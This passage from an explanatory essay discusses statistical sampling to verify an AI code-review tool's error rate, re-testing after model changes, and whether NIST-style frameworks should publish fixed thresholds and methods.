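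Labeling a random sample of the findings that the company releases is safer, because this also captures the reviewers' mistakes. The sample has to be fairly large. If 3 of 300 released findings are unsupported, the true rate could still be as high as 2.9 percent, which is above the 2 percent allowed. With 8 in 800, the upper limit falls just below 2 percent. The measured rate is 1 percent in both cases and would pass, so the company should decide beforehand whether the measured rate or the upper limit has to meet the threshold. NIST leaves this choice to the organization.

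A high score on a public benchmark would be weaker evidence. NIST warns that results from laboratory tests may not carry over to real use, and advises against drawing conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests.

#### Keeping the evidence up to date

The sample shows how the tool performed on certain code at a certain time. Reliability is about performance over time and under stated conditions, so the company should also name the programming languages and model version it tested. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the old results are for a different system, and the company should repeat the test before release. It should also repeat the test if customers begin to use the tool on a new kind of code.

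A monthly sample of 100 findings can detect a large change in the error rate but not a small one. Even if every finding in the sample is supported, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6 percent. A jump from 1 to 10 percent would almost certainly show up, while a rise from 1 to 2 percent would take many months of combined samples to detect. Customer complaints can give an earlier warning, but they can't replace the samples because customers may not notice a well-written false claim.

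For transparency, each finding should record the version of the code, the relevant lines and the output of any test. A customer or auditor can then check the finding without relying on the company's score.

### Should frameworks be more specific?

There are good reasons to keep a framework general. The chapter on trustworthiness says that human judgment should set the metrics and thresholds, because their importance depends on the situation. An error rate that is tolerable in a first draft could be dangerous in a summary of a patient's records. Technology also changes quickly, which is why the OCC expects to update its framework regularly.

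A fixed threshold could also do harm. If a framework required 95 percent of claims to be supported, an operator could reach that figure by splitting the text into smaller claims or adding claims that are easy to support. The figure would look precise but depend on choices that the framework didn't control.

The case against general frameworks is that they are hard to audit against. An auditor can confirm that an operator has a policy on checking citations, but "review and verify" doesn't specify whether ten citations are enough or whether a working link counts as verified. Two operators could say they follow the same action even if one compared every claim with its source and the other had someone glance at a few reports. Customers would have no reason to prefer the more careful one.

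The objection seems right about methods and disclosure, but less so about thresholds. A framework could let each operator choose its own threshold and still require it to publish that threshold in advance, along with the definition of support, the unit it counts, the sample and the checker's error rates. An auditor could then repeat the measurement. AI 800-3 urges evaluators to disclose their assumptions, and GV-1.3-002 suggests setting thresholds before release, but neither requires an operator to publish them. An operator could still choose an easy threshold, but customers could see that it had.
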